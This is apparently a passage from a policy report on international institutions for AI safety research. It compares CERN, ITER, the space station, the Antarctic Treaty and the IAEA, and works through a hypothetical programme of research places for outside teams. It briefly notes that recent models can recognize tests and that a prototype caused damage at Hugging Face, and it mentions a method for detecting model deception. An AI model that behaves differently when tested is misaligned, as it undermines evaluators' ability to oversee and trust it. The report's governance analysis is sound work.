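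Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) describes the effects of this. About 90 scientists could stay because they found jobs with European or American institutions. Roughly 100 doctoral students had to leave but kept access to their data for a year. CERN and its partners had to replace 50 million francs' worth of equipment that Russia had promised, as well as Russian payments of 2.3 million francs a year, about 0.2 percent of what the members now pay.

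CERN did keep its agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research near Moscow, an international organization with 16 member countries, but allowed no new joint projects. Critics told Physics Today that nearly 80 percent of the institute's budget comes from Russia and that it works with institutes under sanctions for helping the Russian military. Others wanted to keep one channel open for the future.

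ITER could not do the same, because its rules do not allow the partners to expel a member, according to Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions*. The campaign site Leave Russia reports that the EU's energy commissioner confirmed this in July 2025. Russia was still taking part in September 2026, when Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) said Brussels faced a dilemma over its reliance on Russian expertise and technology. Russia had shipped a giant ring-shaped magnet to the site during the first winter of the war. ITER has also signed an agreement with Moscow's Kurchatov Institute to conduct joint research and train young scientists.

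The space station's partners depend on each other to run it. Russian engines help to keep it in orbit, and American solar panels supply power to the Russian section. In July 2022 the new head of Russia's space agency said that Russia would leave after 2024, but it later agreed to stay until 2028. Also in July 2022, the American and Russian agencies agreed to exchange seats on their spacecraft, so that each would have someone on the station if its own spacecraft could not fly. Europe ended its work with Russia on a Mars rover, a project that was easier to split up.

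Dependence seems to have protected cooperation better than goodwill did. It also gave Russia leverage over its partners, which CERN largely avoided because Russia supplied so little of its money and had no vote. Excluding a rival from the start has a different drawback. American law has restricted NASA's cooperation with China since 2011, and China built its own space station.

### Early proposals for AI

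In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind and ten co-authors proposed an "AI Safety Project" modelled on CERN and ITER. The project would do only safety research. It would have its own computing power and engineers, recruit leading researchers, and get models through agreements with developers. The American and British governments, companies and civil society groups would probably start it, and other countries would join later so that its findings carried weight worldwide.

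The paper assigns the building of frontier models to a separate body, the Frontier AI Collaborative, which would develop or buy advanced AI and give more countries access to it. According to the paper, the Collaborative could also easily take on safety research.

The paper leaves open whether the safety project is a good idea, because researchers who joined it would move away from the companies that build AI models and might understand the models less well. It suggests letting people work for both the project and a company, though they may then hesitate to criticize the company.

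Chatham House, a London policy institute, assessed a similar "CERN for AI", also meant for safety research, soon after the European Union finalized its AI Act in 2024. It thought such a laboratory could obtain models from several developers and compare them, which no single company can easily do. But the laboratory might miss dangers that appear only when people use a system for a particular purpose. The institute called the idea credible for parts of AI safety research but warned that it could be too expensive, too cumbersome or unnecessary.

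### What European governments have funded

Governments have mostly used CERN's name for other purposes. According to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’*, the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said "We want to replicate the success of CERN" in February 2025 while announcing AI "gigafactories", which are large computing centres for training and running models. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that Europe planned seven of them for about €30 billion.

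EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* also uses the phrase "CERN for AI" for RAISE, a virtual institute. RAISE helps scientists use AI in fields such as materials and climate research, so its work does not include safety research as such or building a general frontier model. Science|Business puts RAISE's core funding at €107 million in grants, less than a tenth of what CERN's members pay in one year.

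Several schemes are meant to build frontier models. The Frontier AI Grand Challenge offered one winner up to 2.5 percent of the EU's shared supercomputing capacity for a year, according to EuroHPC JU (2026), the body that runs the computers. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation* reports that a group led by the Italian company Domyn won with a plan for an open model in all 24 official EU languages. Germany's innovation agency, SPRIND, is running a competition that pays teams up to €25 million each and will support as many as three of them in raising up to €1 billion, according to its *What if the next frontier lab was yours to build?*.

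France, Germany and the European Commission also planned a frontier AI laboratory funded with public and private money. In *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported that the laboratory was due to launch in late March 2026.

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, has proposed a laboratory closer to CERN's size. It would cost €30–35 billion over three years, build "trustworthy" general-purpose models, and admit like-minded countries from outside the EU. Safety would be one of its aims, but it would also compete with American and Chinese developers.

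Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* argues that the Commission's plans fall far short of CERN, which is based on a binding treaty among governments. The Alignment Project is the closest thing to a joint public effort for safety research alone, but it gives grants to researchers elsewhere and has no laboratory of its own.

### With or without a frontier model

A safety laboratory that doesn't build frontier models has to get them from companies. Chatham House expects such a laboratory to learn of new problems late, because companies guard their data and designs, and to struggle to hire people who want to work on the best systems. Companies could also influence what it studies by deciding which models to lend.

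One reply is that much research does not need the newest model. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* points out that researchers can develop tests by sending questions to a model, and can study internals on older ones. The experiment on OpenAI's o3 supports this, since researchers in 2026 used it to learn something about training, a year after OpenAI released the model. But old checkpoints cannot show whether the newest model is dangerous, and an unreleased prototype did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

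A treaty could require members to make their developers give the laboratory access. This would help most if the United States joined, but the US government could still deny access to the laboratory's foreign staff, as it did to foreign nationals with Anthropic's newest models in June 2026.

Even CERN now depends on an AI company for some of its plans. In October it signed a statement of intent with the French developer Mistral to build a model trained on billions of simulated particle collisions (Constantin, 2026, *CERN and Mistral plan an AI foundation model for particle physics*).

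A joint laboratory that built its own frontier model would be free of this dependence, but it would add another competitor to the race and might spread dangerous technology among its members. Supporters can reply that countries with a share in a joint model have less reason to fear falling behind, so they may be more willing to slow down. For this to work, members would have to give up some of their own projects. CERN is a discouraging precedent, since Germany kept running large accelerators in Hamburg for decades after it joined.

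Money is another obstacle. The think tank's €30–35 billion comes to less than €3 billion a quarter, about a third of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A laboratory on that budget would probably produce a model some way behind the best. The laboratory would do little to speed up the leading developers, but it would still have to rely on them to study the most dangerous systems.

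### Construction time

More than 10,000 scientists and engineers spent a decade designing and building CERN's largest accelerator, but AI developers release new models every few months. If a laboratory took three years to set up and a new generation of models appeared every four months, its original research plan would be nine generations out of date when it opened.

Chatham House replies that computing centres are easier to build in stages. A laboratory could start with a few thousand chips and add more later, whereas an accelerator ring is useless until it is complete. The laboratory could also rent computing power while it waited for its own.

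The legal work is harder to shorten. European governments agreed in February 1952 to plan a joint laboratory, but CERN's convention did not take effect until September 1954, and its first accelerator started three years after that. Renting chips would remove most of the wait for equipment but would not speed up the treaty. Governments could avoid both delays by starting inside an existing body, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, and negotiating the treaty while the research was under way. If they chose the institute, the first members would have to accept British control for a few years.

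## Which features would transfer to AI safety research

A government that copied CERN for AI would take on its treaty, its budget and its voting rules, when all it might want is the practice of letting scientists choose the experiments. It could adopt that practice alone. Four questions help to decide whether a single feature is worth borrowing:

1. What problem did the feature solve?
2. What conditions made it work?
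3. Do those conditions hold for AI safety research?
4. If they do not, what else could do the same job?

### Single features and whole regimes

Existing regimes are poor models to copy whole because each was a bargain among particular states over a particular thing. The Antarctic Treaty, for example, covers a continent where much of the value is still untapped, as *Decisions at the end of the world* (2026) notes. Copying the treaty for AI would require developers to give up control of something that already earns them billions.

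Governments have dropped one feature of an agreement and kept another before. In 1994 they removed compulsory technology transfer from the seabed rules but kept the reserved sites. However, some features depend on others. The Antarctic agreement to leave land claims unsettled would be hard to keep without the mining ban, so the second question has to cover the rules around a feature as well as its physical setting.

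On the third question, AI differs from the older cases in several ways:

- **Private ownership:** Companies own the best models, so a government cannot offer access to them as it can offer the use of a port.
- **Commercial value:** Developers lose much more by sharing than Antarctic scientists do.
- **Copying:** A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice.
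- **Speed:** A rule written for today's models may be out of date within a year.
- **Few suppliers:** An agreement needs only a handful of developers, but no one can replace a developer that refuses.
- **Military interest:** Governments may block access even when a developer is willing.

Only the small number of suppliers makes borrowing easier, and even that has a cost.

### The nuclear analogy

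Nuclear technology is a common source of lessons for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on it. Many of them discuss the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

Most analyses of an "IAEA for AI" explain why it might fail. Software is harder to monitor than uranium, it changes faster than an agency can write rules, and private companies control much of it. Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas the bombing of Hiroshima left little doubt about the danger of nuclear weapons.

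Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even when the two things are not much alike. It can supply concepts such as deterrence, make bold proposals easier to discuss, and show what to avoid. After the Second World War, the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which countries would hand all dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw an attempt to lock in the American lead. An AI agreement that froze today's ranking of developers could look much the same to China.

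This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it is less useful to someone designing an institution. The sample also favours the analogy, because Hatz included only works that use nuclear cases to make recommendations about AI.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that IAEA inspection relies on a condition that AI evaluation does not meet, which is that inspectors do not have to match the abilities of what they inspect. IAEA inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes. An AI evaluator can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one, and recent models can often recognize a test. Rost rates the IAEA high for accountability but lower for its power to correct what it finds. The agency's board declared Iran in breach in June 2025, years after the violations. Rost acknowledges that the ratings are one person's judgement,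 but the contrast between counting centrifuges and testing abilities does not depend on them.

Part of the IAEA's method may still transfer, because inspectors can count chips. Hatz cites a 2023 study in which Baker argues that focusing checks on hardware might reduce the problem to a size that nuclear inspectors have handled. Sastry and colleagues, also cited in the review, warn that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material. Released weights add another problem, because people can run a dangerous model without the hardware needed to train one.

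### Other sectors and a conditional treaty

Zeng and colleagues, writing for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, compare five sectors. They recommend nuclear safety's mix of inspection and technical help, and climate science's regular assessments. They also take binding dispute settlement from trade, early warning of outbreaks from public health, and common standards and accident investigation from aviation and shipping.

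The comparison comes close to borrowing features one by one, but it focuses on what each feature achieved and largely omits the conditions it needed. Binding settlement of trade disputes, for example, worked only while the largest economies accepted it. The World Trade Organization's appeals body stopped hearing new cases in December 2019, after the United States blocked the appointment of judges.

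*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals from 2023 onwards and proposes a "conditional AI safety treaty". The treaty would regulate any model trained with more than a threshold amount of computing power. AI safety institutes would set the threshold, test the model at intervals during development, and decide whether the risk was acceptable. If it was not, the state would have to make the developer pause. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and management, and cloud companies would report how much computing power their customers used.

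The limit is far from settled. The proposals in the review range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, a ten-thousandfold difference.

Zeng and colleagues reject copying an existing institution, as do many of the authors Hatz reviewed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a comparison of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering that also found no perfect fit for AI. But the proposals differ on who should be in charge. Zeng and colleagues want a platform with a mandate from the UN General Assembly, where nearly every government has a seat. Scholefield and colleagues give the decisive power to the institutes and say the treaty would have to include the United States and China. Some authors in Hatz's review expect a patchwork of overlapping bodies instead. The UN would give Kenya a more secure role in decisions, but the institutes have the staff who can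 test a model.

Proposals also differ on joint laboratories. Several earlier ones would let only an international laboratory train the most powerful models, while Scholefield and colleagues would not exempt such a laboratory from the rules. That seems right, since a model owned by many governments could be just as dangerous as one owned by a company. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) is more sceptical of the idea, calling a joint American and Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable. It compares an American-led project among allies to the F-35 fighter programme rather than to CERN.

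*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further than a conditional treaty and proposes draft text that would stop anyone from building superintelligence. Under the conditional treaty, a developer could continue if the institutes accepted its evidence, so a safety researcher's finding could decide whether training went ahead.

### Verdicts on eight features

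| Feature | Condition it relied on | Does the condition hold for AI? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes earned by research (Antarctica) | Countries may start research without an owner's permission | Only for open-weight models | Use for votes on test methods |
| Open inspection (Antarctica) | Observers can recognize what the rules forbid | Yes for chips and records, poorly for abilities | Borrow in part |
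| Claims set aside (Antarctica) | Little money depends on who is right | No | Borrow one clause |
| State responsibility for companies (space) | States can supervise the companies | Yes for frontier developers, no for downloaded models | Borrow |
| Cross-waiver (space station) | Partners can bear their own losses | Yes for ordinary damage, no for stolen weights | Borrow with an exception |
| Machine time by merit (CERN) | The owner wants the best science | Not always, if the owner is a developer | Borrow, with outside reviewers |
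| Benefits owed for access (influenza) | The provider has something users need | Yes, but the developer is the provider | Borrow the standard contract |
| Compulsory technology transfer (seabed) | Owners will accept it as the price of joining | No | Reject |

**Votes earned by research.** A country cannot earn a vote through research on a developer's model if the developer refuses it access. Kenya could still earn one through work on open models. For example, the network of institutes could give a vote on test methods to any country that had supplied two usable test suites in the past three years. It should set that number in advance and let a majority decide whether an applicant has reached it. This would avoid the kind of vetoes that Daily Maverick (2026) reports have kept Belarus and Canada from gaining a vote in Antarctica.

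**Open inspection.** Observers could visit a data centre unannounced, count its chips and check its records against the company's declarations, but they would learn less about what the models can do. Occasional visits would also miss too much. If a new generation of models appears every four months, an inspector who comes every five years, about as often as Australia inspects in Antarctica, would see one generation in fifteen. Embedded evaluators with a legal right to stay would work better.

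**Claims set aside.** An agreement on AI safety research could not leave open who owns a model, because too much money depends on the answer. It could, however, address a developer's possible fear that opening its records to researchers would amount to admitting that some law applies to it or that it caused an accident. The agreement could say that taking part proves neither, just as the Antarctic Treaty lets a British scientist work at an Argentine station without conceding Argentina's claim to the land.

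**State responsibility.** The small number of suppliers makes state responsibility more practical, since a government can supervise five frontier developers much more easily than thousands of companies that use their models. It cannot supervise everyone who downloads an open-weight model, but it could be held responsible for whether the developer tested the model properly before releasing it.

**Cross-waivers.** A developer might waive a claim against a university for $50,000 of damage to the developer's servers, but not for leaking a model that cost $1 billion to train. Few developers would sign a waiver that covered leaks, and few universities would sign one that left them with unlimited liability for leaks. A reasonable compromise would cap a university's liability for a careless leak at the amount it can insure, perhaps $1 million, and set no cap for deliberate theft.

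**Machine time by merit.** CERN wants its accelerators to produce good physics, but an AI developer may prefer a study that helps its engineers to a scientifically better one that embarrasses it. Outside reviewers should therefore choose which studies get machine time. The developer could object in writing on security grounds, and a separate panel would decide whether the objection was reasonable.

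**Benefits for access.** Outside researchers have less bargaining power than Indonesia had, so the standard contract is the part worth copying. There are so few developers that a contract signed by five of them would cover most of the field.

The seabed rules on compulsory technology transfer drove away the countries whose technology they were meant to share. Countries would have even more reason to resist sharing AI, because it is more valuable, armies want it, and nobody can take back a copied model. Supervised use, paid training for foreign researchers and free safety tools would achieve some of the same aims without handing over model weights.

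### One hundred research places

A programme for outside researchers could combine several of these features. *After the Award* (2026), a study of academic access to frontier AI, covers ten programmes, including some run by OpenAI and Anthropic. Several offer credits or computing time, but these alone do not give the Kenyan team access to a model checkpoint.

In a hypothetical programme, five frontier developers, four American and one Chinese, each host 20 outside teams a year. Each of the 100 places gives a team six weeks with a model's checkpoints, 50,000 hours of chip time and help from an engineer. At $200,000 a place, the programme costs $20 million a year, which Anthropic spends on computing and infrastructure in less than five hours. Governments split the cost according to the UN scale of assessments. Five hundred teams apply, and independent reviewers rank them. The Kenyan team comes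 130th, partly because it has published little.

If places are allocated in proportion to contributions, the United States gets 22 and China 20, although both already have frontier developers. Kenya, which pays $8,000 a year, gets one place every 25 years. It could probably afford to buy a place for $200,000, but if places were for sale, richer countries could outbid it. The Kenyan team might borrow a British place, but Britain would then have a say in what the team studied.

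If places are awarded on merit alone, the top 100 teams get them and the Kenyans are left out. Reviewers could judge proposals without seeing applicants' names, but a plan to test a model in Swahili would suggest where the team is from. Ranking by merit also favours earlier winners, because a team that has already worked with checkpoints can write a better proposal about them.

The third version reserves 20 places for states without a frontier developer. Reviewers fill 80 places from the full list, then give the other 20 to the highest-ranked remaining teams from those states. If such teams make up a quarter of the applicants and are spread evenly through the ranking, the last reserved place goes to the team in about 160th position, and the Kenyans get in. About five of the 20 would have won a place anyway, so 15 teams ranked between 81st and 100th lose out to 15 ranked between 101st and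 160th. This does little harm if reviewers cannot reliably tell the 90th-best proposal from the 130th.

Switzerland and Norway have no frontier developer either, and their universities could win many of the reserved places. Limiting each state to two places would prevent this, though reviewers would have to accept lower-ranked applicants.

A place in a study also needs to come with some control over it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by the network of institutes. In the July 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation. According to the reports, the exercise's leaders ran those tasks, and the reports do not show Kenya running any model. The automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili, so the people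 best able to notice its mistakes had little control over it.

In the African projects, teams that designed the tests but depended on others for computing power, funding or access to models had at most partial independence. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run tests as part of independence. Poverty doesn't fully explain the pattern, since the records show no model runs by Canada either. The records also don't show whether Kenya or Canada chose its role.

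The reserved places should therefore let teams choose their own question, run the model themselves and publish the result. The programme could also keep five of the 20 places for returning teams, so the Kenyans could repeat their study on a newer model.

### The stray test and the faulty grader

Each version of the rule for dividing places suggests a different answer about who pays for accidents and who gains from discoveries, although the rule itself settles neither question. The table covers the case where the Kenyan team eventually gets in under all three versions.

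| | By contribution | By merit | By merit, with 20 reserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the team gets in | After up to 25 years | When it ranks in the top 100 | This year |
| Who first pays the shop's $40,000 | Kenya, which supplied the place | The university's insurer | A common fund |
| What Kenya gets from the $10 million saving | $4,000, if states divide gains as they divide costs | The published method | The published method, a second visit and two training places |

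The common fund would be cheap. If each of the 100 studies had a 2 percent chance of causing $40,000 of damage, a reserve of $200,000 would cover the damage in about 98 years out of 100, provided the accidents were independent and none was as serious as the Hugging Face break-in.

The Kenyan team's method for detecting deception also makes training cheaper, so the programme needs a publication rule. The rule could allow immediate publication if the likely saving was below 5 percent of the cost of a training run, and require a staged release over six months if it was higher. The Kenyan method saves about 1 percent, so the team could publish at once. The developer should not make the estimate alone, because it could delay an embarrassing paper by claiming a large saving.

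### Refusal, withdrawal and leaks

A developer could refuse to take part. If one American developer did, the programme would lose 20 places and, more seriously, any chance to study that developer's models, which the other four could not make up for. Governments pay for the places, so refusing would save the developer little money, but its staff would have less work and the company would avoid some unwelcome findings.

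The programme could at least announce every refusal. Rost notes that nothing in Britain requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public when a developer withholds a model from the AI Security Institute. If publicity did not work, a government with a large market could make hosting researchers a condition of selling there. It would also have to guard against token compliance, such as developers offering only old models or very short visits. Charnock and colleagues consider 20 working days the minimum even for basic assurance.

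Withdrawal by the United States would do more damage than withdrawal by another state. The programme would lose 80 of its 100 places, or at least all of those held by foreigners. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which North Korea left in 2003, requires 90 days' notice of withdrawal. If the programme required the same notice, a six-week study already under way could finish with 48 days to spare.

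A notice period is useful only if the government respects it, and the American directive of June 2026 took effect immediately. Congress could protect the programme by exempting approved researchers from such orders, though it could also repeal the exemption. The programme should therefore have a fallback. If it lost the American places and the American contribution to its costs, it would have about $11.6 million a year to spend on computing time for open-weight models. The teams could keep working, but they would learn little about the closed American models. If Kenya withdrew instead, the next eligible team would take its place.

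Leaks are harder to reverse. With eight people in each team, 800 visitors a year would pass through the programme. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious leak, the chance of at least one such leak in a year would be nearly 8 percent. Letting only two members of each team see sensitive material would reduce it to about 2 percent.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* describes three ways visiting researchers could expose a model. They might copy its weights, use its answers to train an imitation, or learn enough about its design to build something similar. The paper suggests dividing information so that nobody sees all of it, and controlling how researchers use the model. The Kenyan team could do its study by sending its questions to the developer's servers and taking away only the results, without holding the weights.

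The agreement should also specify what happens after a leak. If it limits suspension to the team responsible, a developer cannot use one visitor's carelessness to justify removing everyone.

The conversations with the engineer are the hardest part to secure. The Kenyans need to know what changed between two checkpoints, and the answer may include a training trick short enough to remember. The engineer could reply in writing after a colleague has checked the answer for secrets, but this might take up several of the team's 30 working days.
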